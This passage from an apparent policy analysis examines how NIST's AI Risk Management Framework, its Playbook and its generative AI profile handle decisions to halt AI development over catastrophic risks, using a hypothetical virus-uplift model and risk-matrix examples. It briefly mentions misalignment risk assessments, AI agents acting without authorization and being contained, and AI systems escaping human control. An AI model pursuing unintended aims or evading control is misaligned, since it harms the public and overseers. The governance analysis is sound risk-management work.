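Three subcategories cover the decision itself: MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance, MANAGE 1.1, on whether to proceed, and GOVERN 2.3, on who is responsible.

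MAP 1.5 should come well before the test results. In the Playbook, NIST suggests several ways to go about setting a tolerance:

- Use existing regulations and sector guidelines where there are any.
- Set levels of tolerance and assign an appropriate amount of oversight to each.
- Identify a maximum tolerance, above which the organization will not deploy the system or will retire it early.
- Record trade-offs between the characteristics of trustworthiness, and plan what to do about them, which can include removing the system from development or use.
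- Review uses other than the intended one, especially in high-risk settings.

One of the written questions is how the organization identified its maximum tolerance. This is useful in the virus case because an outsider who saw the answer could judge whether the company chose 1 in 10,000 in a serious attempt to set a limit or because it expected to stay under that number.

A maximum tolerance is the closest thing in the Playbook to a trigger for stopping, but it is optional, and its stated consequences concern only deployment and early retirement. NIST says that tolerances inform decisions about whether to continue development, but not that development should end when the maximum is exceeded.

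NIST also says under MAP 1.5 that go/no-go decisions can take account of stakeholders' feedback but "remain independent from stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests". This would be one of the Playbook's strongest safeguards if "stakeholders" clearly included the company's own executives and investors, because the company's own interest in a release is the one most likely to affect the decision. The word does include them in ordinary business usage, but in the same sentence stakeholders are people who give feedback, which sounds more like customers and outside groups.

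Even if executives count as stakeholders, financial interests can still influence the decision through the organization's risk tolerance. NIST suggests that an organization consider financial, business and reputational risks, among others, when it sets its tolerance. A developer that would go bankrupt without a new product could take this into account when setting its tolerance, and then make a fully independent decision by comparing the model with that tolerance.

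The Playbook entry for MAP 1.5 says that an organization may consider a "no-go" for a specific system if mapping its risks is prohibitively difficult. This goes further than some companies wanted. ITI, the technology trade body, had argued that an absence of data should not justify halting all work on a technology. The virus developer might have this difficulty mapping its model's risks, because the only conclusive test would be to let novices try to make the virus, which no responsible company would do. But NIST says only that an organization may consider a "no-go", so the developer could consider one and still release the model.

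MANAGE 1.1 calls for the organization to determine whether the system achieves its intended purposes and to decide whether development or deployment should proceed. The virus developer's model might achieve its purpose of writing excellent software and still be too dangerous to release. NIST does not say how an organization should use its findings about risk to make this decision, or that any particular finding should stop development or deployment.

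GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. If the virus developer released the model, its chief executive could not easily blame the engineers who ran the test. The subcategory also assigns these decisions to people with the authority to stop a profitable project. But they usually have the most to lose from stopping it, since their pay and reputation depend on the company's success.

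Other suggestions in the Playbook could help staff who disagree with the decision. Under GOVERN 1.2, it suggests that an organization's AI risk policies should let whistleblowers report serious concerns. Under GOVERN 1.4, it suggests policies on publishing risk management material such as impact assessments, audits and test results. These policies would make a bad decision harder to hide, but would not give anyone else the power to reverse it.

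NIST has never proposed giving that power to the people at risk. It said in the concept paper that all stakeholders, including affected communities, should be involved in risk management, and in the second draft it described the role of end users and affected groups as "consultative". Schuett and Anderljung had suggested giving such people more weight by having organizations rank risks partly by "optionality", meaning how far people can choose not to be subject to a system's effects. Nobody can opt out of a pandemic, so the virus risk would have moved up the list. NIST did not adopt the idea.

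The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, says in its *FLI Response to NIST Request for Information* that the framework lacks guidance on tolerable risk thresholds and that NIST should explain how to identify unacceptable risks. Such guidance would help a conscientious developer decide when to stop, but the framework does not assign that decision to anyone outside the company, and the guidance would not change this.

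### Self-judgment in 2026

Two events in 2026 involving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show what can happen when a leading developer judges its own risks. Neither event was a test of NIST's framework.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, organized a statement criticizing the company and cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

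The cessation provision applies to any organization whose system presents unacceptable risk, whatever its competitors are doing. Competition is still a serious argument against committing to stop. If one company stops and its competitors carry on, the world may be no safer, and the company that stopped may have been the most careful of them.

The episode also illustrates a general weakness of voluntary limits, which is that a company can remove its own commitment when keeping it would be most expensive. The framework would not prevent this, since NIST expects risk tolerances to change over time and does not ask organizations to justify changes to outsiders.

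The other event was a review by METR, an organization that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

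METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

This is fairly good evidence for outside review. The company and the reviewer agreed on the rating but gave different reasons for it, so a reader who looked only at the rating would have missed what the review added. The risk may stay low as models improve if good safeguards are the reason it is low now. But if it is low because the models are limited, the rating could be out of date by the next release, and the company needs to decide in advance what result would make it stop.

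As an outside reviewer, METR could criticize Anthropic's reasoning, but it could not have ordered the company to stop if it had disagreed with the conclusion. The independent assessors in MEASURE 1.3 would also lack that authority.

### How a system would be shut down

Suppose the virus developer had released its model before running the test, and its executives now decide to withdraw it. They would first need to know where it is. GOVERN 1.6 covers inventories of AI systems, and NIST says there that a good inventory lets people quickly find information such as how many models are deployed and how many users they affect. The inventory can also hold incident response plans and the names of the people responsible for each system.

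MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system, and for people who understand that they are responsible for using them. For example, a developer might have an engineer on call who can cut off access to the model, and an older model ready to take over.

The condition in MANAGE 2.4 is a poor match for the cessation provision, though, because it applies to systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. A terrorist's use of the model to plan an attack would clearly be such an outcome. The case is less clear when the only evidence is a test in which the model answered questions accurately, because its developer built it to do that, and the danger comes from how well it did so. A developer would do better to prepare the same mechanisms for any system whose risk might prove unacceptable, whether or not it was malfunctioning.

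GOVERN 1.7 covers decommissioning, which means taking a system out of service for good. The organization should have procedures for doing this safely, without increasing risks or reducing its own trustworthiness. This partly clarifies the phrase "in a safe manner" in the cessation provision. If a hospital relies on the model to summarize patients' records, an instant shutdown could hurt patients. The developer might instead block all questions about biology immediately and give the hospital a week to switch to something else.

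Deleting the model would not necessarily be the safest choice. NIST warns in the Playbook's entry on GOVERN 1.7 that indiscriminate deletion can increase an organization's risk, for example because investigators may need the system later. But if the developer keeps the model, someone could steal it. For a system that could help start a pandemic, the developer would have to weigh its value as evidence against the danger of keeping it, and NIST does not discuss how.

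A system's effects can also outlast it. Under MAP 1.1, NIST suggests that organizations work out how to track impacts after decommissioning. In the virus case, these could include plans that users had already saved. If the developer had let people download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer could not deactivate those copies. In MANAGE 2.4, NIST assumes that the organization still controls the system. For a model with downloadable weights, the developer's last chance to stop may be when it decides whether to release them.

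ITI repeatedly asked NIST for a separate "Respond" function for incidents such as breaches and unexpected adverse outcomes, modeled on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which separates responding from recovering. It argued that folding incident response into MANAGE "downplays the significance of having a discrete plan in place". ITI had in mind steps like retraining a model or adjusting metrics, not ending a project, but a separate function would have been a natural place to say who can order a shutdown and how quickly it has to happen. NIST kept four functions and left incident response spread across GOVERN and MANAGE.

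### What would allow work to resume

A stop under the cessation provision lasts until the organization can sufficiently manage the risks. NIST does not say how the organization should show that it can or who should check. For MANAGE 2.4, the Playbook suggests that organizations set their own thresholds for deactivating a system and criteria for putting an updated one back into use.

The virus developer might try to meet the condition in at least three ways. First, it could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter, and repeat the test with these safeguards turned on. Suppose that 2 of the 20 novices with the model now write a workable plan, compared with 1 of the 20 without it. That difference is too small to mean much, so little evidence remains that the risk is present. The developer would still need to check that a determined person could not get around the safeguards,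 but it would have a reasonable case for resuming on either reading of "unacceptable".

The company could instead leave the model unchanged and buy insurance. This is a transfer of risk under MANAGE 1.3, and it would protect the company's shareholders, but an outbreak would be just as likely and would kill as many people. It would be hard to call the risk "sufficiently managed", although no sentence in the framework rules that out.

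The developer could also raise its tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and record that it accepts the risk. On the fixed-limit reading, this would not allow work to resume, because a company cannot make a catastrophic risk acceptable by accepting it. Work could resume on the tolerance reading, since the risk would now be within the company's limit even though the model had not changed. A simple rule that a company may not raise its tolerance to restart work it has stopped would prevent this, but NIST did not include one.

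More recent voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), covers shutting down unwanted activity by AI agents and verifying that the agents are contained before they resume. It is about agents that act without authorization, so it would be little help to a developer whose model did just what the testers asked.

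## Whether likelihood and magnitude ratings can handle rare, extreme harms

The advisers in the virus case put the yearly chance of a major outbreak between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. MAP 5.1 calls for such an estimate, and the developer needs one before it can compare the risk with its tolerance. Ratings of likelihood and magnitude work well for harms that happen often enough to be counted, like the hospital's ranking errors. For a disaster that has never happened, there are no past cases from which to estimate likelihood, and some common ways of combining the two ratings rank it below much smaller harms.

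### What MAP 5.1 leaves open

MAP 5.1 applies to "each identified impact", so an organization records a likelihood and a magnitude for every benefit or harm it lists. NIST does not specify the form of either entry, so a percentage, a range or a word such as "unlikely" would satisfy the subcategory.

It also doesn't specify what period a likelihood should cover. If a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, a harm with a 1 in a million chance per conversation would occur about ten times a day. To compare its risks, an organization has to express their likelihoods over the same period, such as a year.

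NIST's Playbook suggests setting up scales for impact but not for likelihood, and it doesn't explain how to combine the two. Its simplest example of an impact scale, red-amber-green, has only three levels. If red starts at one death, an accident that kills five people and a pandemic that kills a million get the same color. Raising the threshold to 1,000 deaths separates them, but the accident might then be rated amber, the same as a broken leg.

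The advice to apply scales uniformly across all systems makes this harder. A company that runs both a customer service chatbot and a frontier model needs one scale that covers everything from a wrong refund to a pandemic. Uniformity is still useful, because without it the team with the most dangerous model could rate it on a more lenient scale than other teams use. The obvious remedy is to add more levels to the scale.

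Each of the other methods in the Playbook entry helps with only part of the estimate. An epidemiologist could estimate magnitude by simulating how far a virus would spread after its release, but not the chance that anyone will release it. Econometric methods rely on past data, so they suit effects such as lost jobs better than unprecedented disasters. Red teaming can show that a model will give testers dangerous help, but not how many people would seek that help or succeed with it.

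### Evidence about an event that has never happened

MAP 5.1 lists five sources of evidence. All of them can contribute something to an estimate for an unprecedented disaster, but most contribute little.

| Source in MAP 5.1 | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use | How many people will use the system, and for what | Leaves out misuse unless the organization expects it |
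| Past uses of AI in similar contexts | A ceiling on the likelihood, if nothing has gone wrong | The ceiling is high unless the record is very long |
| Public incident reports | Near-misses and smaller failures of the same kind | Contain no example of the disaster itself |
| Feedback from people outside the team | Judgments from specialists, such as virologists | The organization chooses whom to ask |
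| "Other data" | Tests, simulations and structured expert estimates | NIST does not say which data would be good enough |

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If a disaster has a yearly probability *p*, the chance that similar systems run for a total of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of thumb that, with 95% confidence, the yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. So 100 years without a disaster would show only that the probability is below about 3% a year. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, an organization would need about 30,000 years without a disaster, or 30,000 similar systems each running for one year without one. Even that record would be of limited use for assessing a new model that can do things its predecessors could not.

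The most promising source is therefore the vaguest one, "other data". An analyst who cannot observe the whole disaster can split it into steps and look for evidence about each. In the virus case, having the model raised the share of novices who wrote a workable plan by 35 percentage points. Suppose the analyst also guesses that three people a year would try, that 1 in 1,000 of those with a workable plan would manage to make the virus, and that 1 in 10 of those would cause a major outbreak. Multiplying gives 3 × 0.35 × 0.001 × 0.1, or roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. (These figures are invented too.)

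Only the 35% comes from a test. If each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be anything from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 1,200, which is almost the advisers' whole range. The method also covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of. But it is more informative than "very unlikely" alone, because a critic can see which guess matters and dispute it, and the developer can run more tests on the weakest step.

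MAP 5.1 permits this kind of analysis but does not call for it. Its five sources are alternatives, with "or" before the last, so a company could search the public incident reports, find no pandemics, record a low likelihood and say that it had followed the subcategory. MAP 5.1 also does not call for estimates to be given as ranges. NIST comes closer in its introduction to MEASURE, which says that testing and performance assessment should come with "associated measures of uncertainty". Repeating those words in MAP 5.1 would have been useful, because an estimate for a rare disaster may be highly uncertain.

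### From the estimate to a priority

Once an organization has its estimates, three more subcategories affect what happens to them.

MEASURE 1.1 covers choosing ways to measure the risks an organization has listed. In the initial draft, it applied to all "enumerated" risks. NIST narrowed it to the most significant risks in the second draft, then restored the full list in version 1.0, starting with the most significant.

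The final wording is better for extreme risks than the second draft's, because a risk that looks minor at first stays on the list. But it is somewhat circular, because an organization has to judge which risks are most significant before it has measured them, and for a rare disaster that first judgment may depend on the same weak evidence. If the organization rates the disaster as very unlikely, it may measure that risk last, when the time or money could already have run out.

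NIST suggests in the Playbook that an organization document why it will not or cannot measure a risk. This is useful because somebody at the virus developer would have to write down why the company had not tested its model's knowledge of biology, and an auditor or a court might later read the explanation. But the company could satisfy the subcategory whether it skipped the test because it could not do it safely or because it did not want to pay for it.

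MEASURE 3.2, on risks that are hard to assess, is a weak request, since a company can consider ways of tracking them and then not use any. The Playbook entry is more specific. It suggests naming the people responsible for tracking emergent risks, and it lists several possible processes:

- ways for people to seek redress for faulty outputs
- bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws
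- human-centered design and research on how people use the system
- engagement with communities that the system affects or could affect

Most of these are ways to find faults that users run into fairly often. Redress for faulty outputs, for instance, can't address a pandemic until it has begun. Bug bounties are the exception, because a developer could use one to look for warning signs. NIST's references include a bounty that Twitter offered in 2021 for finding algorithmic bias. The developer in the virus example could offer one for getting past its model's safeguards on biology, and could learn something about one step on the way to an outbreak from the number of successful claims.

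The same entry suggests recording how often such risks occur, which works badly for a disaster that has never happened. A company that followed the suggestion literally would record a rate of zero, and multiplying that rate by severity gives zero, however severe the disaster. A sensible company would instead record the rate of warning signs, but the entry does not mention them.

Under MANAGE 1.2, an organization uses the ratings to decide which documented risks to treat first, "based on impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". A potential disaster that the organization documented but could not measure is therefore still considered for treatment. But it may have no likelihood rating, and NIST does not explain how to rank a risk without one. NIST does warn that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily low, which implies that the organization shouldn't treat a missing likelihood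 as zero.

The reference to resources and methods in MANAGE 1.2 creates a further difficulty. Companies usually know how to retrain a model that gives biased answers, but there may be no reliable way to stop determined people from misusing a model whose weights they have downloaded. If lack of a method lowers a risk's priority, a company will fix the bias and leave the larger danger unaddressed. One could equally argue that a severe risk with no known treatment is the best reason not to release the model. MANAGE 1.2 does not specify whether lack of a method should raise or lower a risk's priority.

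On the Playbook page, NIST writes "or available resources" instead of "and available resources" in the subcategory. This looks like an editing slip, but taken literally, it would let an organization set its priorities by available resources alone.

The Playbook entry also suggests giving more oversight and resources to systems with lower risk tolerances. A company with almost no tolerance for mass deaths could then put the virus model at the top of its list, whatever likelihood it had recorded. This may be the easiest way to follow MANAGE 1.2 and still protect against rare disasters, but it works only if the company has already chosen a low tolerance.

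### Two harms in a five-by-five matrix

Many organizations combine likelihood and magnitude in a risk matrix. They score each from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and address the risks with the highest products first. NIST does not recommend this method in the framework, but it is an easy way to follow MAP 5.1 and MANAGE 1.2. The following example is not NIST's.

An organization has identified two harms. Harm A has a 40% chance each year of killing 5 people. Harm B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000,000 people.

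| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Deaths if it happens | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 100 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Magnitude score | 3 | 5 |
| Matrix score | 12 | 5 |

Harm B has 50 times as many expected deaths as Harm A, but the matrix scores A higher, at 12 to 5, because it compresses the difference in magnitude far more than the difference in likelihood. A is 4,000 times as likely as B, which the scores reduce to 4 to 1. B would kill 200,000 times as many people as A, which the scores reduce to 5 to 3.

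The matrix also caps the scores of rare harms. A harm with a likelihood of 1 can score at most 5, even if it would kill everyone on Earth. It would rank below a harm with a likelihood of 3 and a magnitude of 2, which would score 6.

One remedy is to make each level ten times the one below it and add the scores instead of multiplying them. The scores then act as exponents of ten, and adding exponents is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers. Harm B has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and a magnitude of 10⁶ deaths, so its exponents add up to 2, or 100 expected deaths. Harm A's exponents are about −0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 0.3, or 2 expected deaths, so B ranks first. But five levels would not be enough, because a scale like this needs seven to run from one death to a million.

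The example so far assumes that B's probability is known, but in practice it might be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000.

| Yearly probability of harm B | Expected deaths per year | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

The expected deaths vary by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix score stays the same. Someone who saw only the score would not know that the organization's experts disagreed, or by how much.

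The uncertainty matters much less for ranking the two risks than for deciding how much to spend on them. B has more expected deaths than A whenever its probability is above 1 in 500,000, which is true of nearly all the range. But if two equally credible experts gave the two ends of the range, the average of their probabilities would be about 1 in 2,000, or 500 expected deaths a year. The geometric mean, which averages the probabilities on a logarithmic scale, would be about 1 in 32,000, or 32 expected deaths a year. People can reasonably prefer either method, so a company should record the range and say how it chose a single figure from it.

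Putting A first has some merit, because the organization probably has good evidence about A and can check within a few years whether its precautions are working. B's probability might be little more than a guess, and if guesses about enormous harms always came first, anyone could move a risk to the top of the list by imagining a worse disaster. This is a good reason to demand specific evidence before adding B to the list, but it doesn't justify giving B a low score after experts have reviewed the evidence and concluded that 1 in 10,000 is plausible.

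Giving extra weight to very large disasters, which the definition of risk that NIST uses also permits, would put B even further ahead.

### What NIST's older risk guide gives

SP 800-30, the precedent that the UC Berkeley researchers cited, is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. The current version, published in 2012, covers risks to information systems. It goes further than the AI framework by providing scales for both impact and likelihood and a table for combining them. Its likelihood scale for errors, accidents and acts of nature is below.

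| Level | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects | More than 100 times a year |
| High | A severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss or loss of life | 10 to 100 times a year |
| Moderate | A serious effect, such as significant harm to people that does not threaten life | 1 to 10 times a year |
| Low | A limited effect, such as minor harm to people | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years |
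| Very low | A negligible effect | Less than once in 10 years |

The scale covers effects on the organization, individuals, other organizations and the nation, so it includes harm to outsiders, but it was not designed to distinguish between disasters. One death is enough for "high", and the only higher level, "very high", is for "multiple" effects of the same kind, so five deaths and a million deaths could both be rated "very high".

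The likelihood scale is a bigger problem for rare events. Its lowest level covers everything that happens less than once in 10 years, so it groups an event expected every 11 years with one expected every million years. Harm B would be rated "very low" across its whole range of estimates. It would get the same rating even if its probability were 1 in 11 a year, which would mean about 90,000 deaths a year on average.

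In the table that combines the two scales, an event with very low likelihood and very high impact is rated a low risk, the highest rating possible at that likelihood. NIST describes a low risk as one where the event could be expected to have "a limited adverse effect", which is a poor description of an event that kills a million people.

The guide can give a higher risk rating when assessors rate likelihood in two steps. They first rate how likely an event is to occur, then how likely it is to do harm if it occurs, and use another table to combine these into an overall likelihood. If a very unlikely event is almost certain to do harm once it occurs, its overall likelihood is "low" instead of "very low". With a very high impact, that makes the risk moderate, whereas rating likelihood in one step would make it low.

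Harm A has a 40% chance of occurring per year, which puts it in the "low" likelihood band. Assessors could rate its impact as "high" if they counted the five deaths as one severe effect, or "very high" if they counted them as several.

| Harm | Likelihood rated in one step | Likelihood rated in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, with high impact | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| A, with very high impact | Moderate risk | High risk |
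| B | Low risk | Moderate risk |

B ties with A at best. So although the guide includes catastrophic effects in its impact scale, it removes most of their influence for rare events when it combines impact with likelihood. That makes it a poor precedent for setting priorities among catastrophic risks.

Deliberate attacks have a separate likelihood scale that uses no frequencies. Assessors consider an adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets to judge how likely the adversary is to act. This scale avoids the 10-year cutoff but fits AI misuse badly, because the guide's adversaries exploit an organization's own dependence on computers, as hackers do when they attack its network. A terrorist who used a company's model to attack the public would be a different kind of threat.

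NIST also allows organizations to drop an attack from consideration if they have identified no adversary capable of it. That makes sense for a bank's computer network, but it could be a serious mistake for the virus developer, because the worry is that the model would enable people to carry out attacks they can't carry out now. The company would have to consider what adversaries could do once they had the model.

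These flaws arise partly from using the guide outside its intended field. Information systems fail often, so bands of 1, 10 and 100 events a year are sensible for them. NIST calls the scales a starting point and expects organizations to tailor them, so a developer could add likelihood levels for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and impact levels for thousands and millions of deaths. It would also need a new table for combining them. An appendix on ranking risks with similar scores suggests asking how large the immediate and future impacts would be, which could rank B above A if the two were tied, but not if A had already scored a level higher.

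### What Barrett and colleagues add

Barrett and colleagues built their impact scale for AI on the one in SP 800-30. They kept its five levels and nearly all of its wording but made two changes. The first was to replace "the Nation" with "the Nation or society as a whole", so that assessors would count harm beyond one country. The second, more important change was to add a list of factors under "high" impact that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

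- AI systems could fail in the same way at the same time across critical infrastructure or essential services.
- Small or separate harms could build up or combine across a society, as when a widely used system has the same bias against large numbers of people.
- The system could have many high-impact uses or misuses beyond its intended one. Large language models are an example, as are systems that could help improve the most advanced AI.
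- The system could do great harm by pursuing a badly specified goal, such as a short-term measure that stands in for what its designers really want.

The list partly makes up for missing evidence, because a company can check these factors by examining the system, without waiting for an incident. In the earlier example, where nobody at the company thought of viruses, staff using MAP 5.1 alone might never have listed anything worse than leaked data. With this scale, they would have reason to consider a "high" rating and look for dangerous misuses, because they were building a general-purpose model and such models can have many. They would still have to work out what those misuses were.

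Barrett and colleagues also advise organizations to look beyond the most likely scenarios and consider "Black Swan" events, which are novel or extreme and take people by surprise. Organizations should still consider a scenario when they cannot yet measure its probability or consequences, especially if the impact could be severe or catastrophic. This advice is much clearer than MEASURE 3.2. An organization could follow it by entering the scenario in its risk register, the list of risks that many companies already keep, and leaving the probability blank.

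The guidance on timing also helps. It recommends reassessing risks at major milestones or at least once a year, and considering effects beyond the next year for very powerful or general-purpose systems. It also recommends deciding in advance which events should prompt a new assessment, such as the failure of a safeguard or the arrival of much more capable AI sooner than expected. Assessors could then reconsider a low rating when the facts change, instead of leaving it in the register for years.

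"Accrued" risks, a category from the Future of Life Institute, show why it matters to assess risk over longer periods. They are improbable in the short term but become significant over time. Suppose that 20 companies each release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing harm B, and that the risks are independent. Over 25 years, the chance that at least one of the models causes it is about 5%. Each company could accurately record its own yearly risk as very low, and no company's risk register would include the 5% figure.

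The largest gap in this scale is that it rates only magnitude. Barrett and colleagues do not provide a likelihood scale or a new way to combine likelihood and magnitude ratings. If a company used their impact scale with the rest of SP 800-30, harm B would still be a low or moderate risk, and it would still score 5 in the five-by-five matrix. Their advice would keep B on the list without ranking it higher.

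Their scale also inherits the problem of grouping very different severe harms in the top levels. It has no level for the death of thousands or millions. The new factors are listed under "high", not "very high", although a simultaneous failure of several countries' power grids would surely have multiple catastrophic effects. They allow an organization to use numerical estimates and thresholds instead of the verbal levels, which would solve the problem for a company willing to choose the numbers.

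The factors may also be too broad to distinguish between frontier models. Almost any leading language model has many potential high-impact misuses, so nearly all would be rated "high". That rating helps identify which systems need a thorough assessment, and the researchers suggest adapting their guidance into screening questions for this purpose. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model would get the same rating for it as for last year's model, and would need test results on what each model can do to tell them apart.

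## Whether later profiles and laws have made the passages usable

An organization that applies version 1.0 to an extreme risk has to supply its own definition of catastrophe, risk scales and risk limit. NIST, researchers at UC Berkeley and several state legislatures have since written documents that could supply some of these. The documents are more helpful for deciding which disasters to look for than for anything else, and deciding when to stop is where they help least.

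### NIST's profile for generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1) applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST released it in July 2024 because a 2023 executive order had called for a companion to the framework. The White House rescinded that order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the profile on its website in mid-2026.

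In the profile, NIST describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The first is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", meaning easier access to information or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The others include false statements, biased output, loss of privacy and cyberattacks. In the draft that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) commented on, the first category was called only "CBRN Information". The addition of "or Capabilities" matters because a system that designs a new toxin does more than repeat published information.

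A company could follow MAP 5.1 without ever considering viruses, which is one of the main weaknesses of version 1.0. The profile fixes this by naming biological weapons in the first item on its list, where staff who read it will see them.

NIST suggests more than 200 actions in the profile. It lists each one under a subcategory and labels it with the risks it addresses. The CBRN label appears on 31 actions across 17 subcategories.

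| Function | Subcategories with CBRN actions | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 2.1, 3.2, 4.1 | 13 | Involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks |
| MAP | 1.1, 4.1, 5.1 | 4 | Document foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organization's risk tolerance |
| MEASURE | 1.1, 1.3, 2.3, 2.6 | 9 | Check how the system handles requests for help with creating weapons |
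| MANAGE | 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 4.1 | 5 | Review training data for CBRN information and remove it where appropriate |

Some of these actions respond to problems that people had pointed out in the framework. The UC Berkeley researchers had wanted MAP 1.1 to cover misuse, and NIST now suggests under that subcategory that organizations document foreseeable misuse and illegal uses. Under GOVERN 1.3, it suggests that developers have a test plan and a response policy before developing a highly capable model, so that they can periodically check it for dangerous CBRN or hacking abilities. A developer that followed this suggestion would commit to the tests before knowing the results, which would make it harder to avoid bad news by not testing.

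While NIST was writing the profile, Ee and colleagues asked it for something similar, and for outside assessors to have enough access and authority. NIST suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, and under MEASURE 1.3 it suggests that people who run certain feedback exercises, such as red teaming, should not have helped develop the same model. MEASURE 1.3 does not specify how much access assessors should get.

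The advice on whistleblowers is less helpful for rare disasters. NIST suggests protecting staff who report a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. A biologist who suspects that a model could help someone make a virus, but has not yet tested that suspicion, might not qualify.

The profile adds very little to MAP 5.1, the subcategory on likelihood and magnitude. NIST lists six actions under it, and only one has the CBRN label. That action is to prioritize public feedback exercises according to estimates of risk. Another action calls for ranking risks by likelihood and potential impact, but it concerns misinformation, deepfakes and tampered content, which are common harms. The profile does not repeat this rating method for weapons, where rating is hardest, and it has no impact or likelihood scale for them.

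### How the profile treats stopping

NIST repeats most of the cessation provision in two of the profile's suggested actions under GOVERN 1.3, but changes the last example and the instruction.

| | Version 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| First example | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | Same |
| Second example | "severe harms are actually occurring" | Same |
| Third example | "catastrophic risks are present" | "large-scale risks could occur" |
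| What to do | Cease development and deployment safely until the risks can be sufficiently managed | Reevaluate risk tolerances, and devise a plan to halt development or deployment |

The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the profile. "Large-scale" is also undefined, and it seems to set a lower bar, since a data breach affecting millions of people is large in scale without being a catastrophe. "Could occur" avoids the question of when a risk is "present", but it is also broader, since nearly any capable model could conceivably lead to some large-scale harm.

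The profile's trigger is broader, but its consequence is weaker. Under version 1.0, an organization in this position should stop, whereas under the profile it should reconsider how much risk it tolerates and have a plan for stopping. NIST does not say in the profile that the organization should carry out the plan, although a plan to halt a system that "poses unacceptable negative risk" has little purpose otherwise.

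The plan is still an improvement in one respect, because it gets a company to make some decisions early. In the virus case, the executives had to work out what to stop, who would stop it and what would happen to the hospital that relied on the model. A company that had followed the profile would have settled some of these questions before the test results came in, when no one's bonus depended on the answers.

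The wording also gives modest support to the fixed-limit reading of "unacceptable". NIST suggests that organizations reevaluate their tolerances "to account for unacceptable negative risk", which implies that some risks are unacceptable whatever tolerance the organization has chosen. If a risk were unacceptable only when it exceeded the organization's tolerance, there would be no reason to change the tolerance in response to it. The support is modest because NIST wrote the profile 18 months after version 1.0 and may not have had this question in mind.

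Elsewhere, the organization clearly sets its own tolerance. NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and reviewing them in go/no-go decisions, but it gives no figures. Under MANAGE 2.4, it suggests establishing specific criteria for deactivating a system "in accordance with set risk tolerances and appetites", and procedures for escalating incidents to the organization's risk management authority when a system meets the criteria. A system can meet those criteria without malfunctioning, so they suit the virus model better than the original subcategory does.

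Under MANAGE 1.3 in the profile, NIST suggests that organizations "mitigate, transfer, or avoid" risks that exceed their tolerance. This leaves out accepting the risk, which version 1.0 also allows. A developer following the profile could therefore no longer accept such a risk and carry on, but it could still buy insurance and say that it had transferred the risk, or raise its tolerance.

The profile leaves out 23 of the framework's 72 subcategories, including the three that cover the decision to stop: MAP 1.5, MANAGE 1.1 and GOVERN 2.3. NIST says its working group concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents, and that it may add other subcategories later. The original versions still apply to generative AI, but the profile adds nothing to them, and the GOVERN 1.3 actions only partly make up for this.

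### Risks without an evidence base

NIST says it limited the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. It did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. That presumably explains why none of the 12 categories is about AI systems escaping human control, a risk for which there was less evidence in 2024 than there is now.

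The rule is hard to reconcile with the entry on weapons, the first risk on the list, where the evidence largely indicated that the risk was small. NIST begins the entry with the words "In the future" and writes that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it describes. It cites research finding that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provides, and it notes that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and facilities.

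Including it was still sensible, because researchers had run experiments on the question and specialized biological design tools were improving. If experiments on one step toward a disaster can count as an evidence base, NIST can list a risk before it has killed anyone. NIST could have said so, because a reader might think the rule covers only harms that have already happened.

The finding about minimal help concerned models from 2023 and early 2024, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026. NIST said future updates might add risks and recommended monitoring the ability of AI tools to help with weapons planning. A company that still relied on the 2024 finding would be ignoring that advice.

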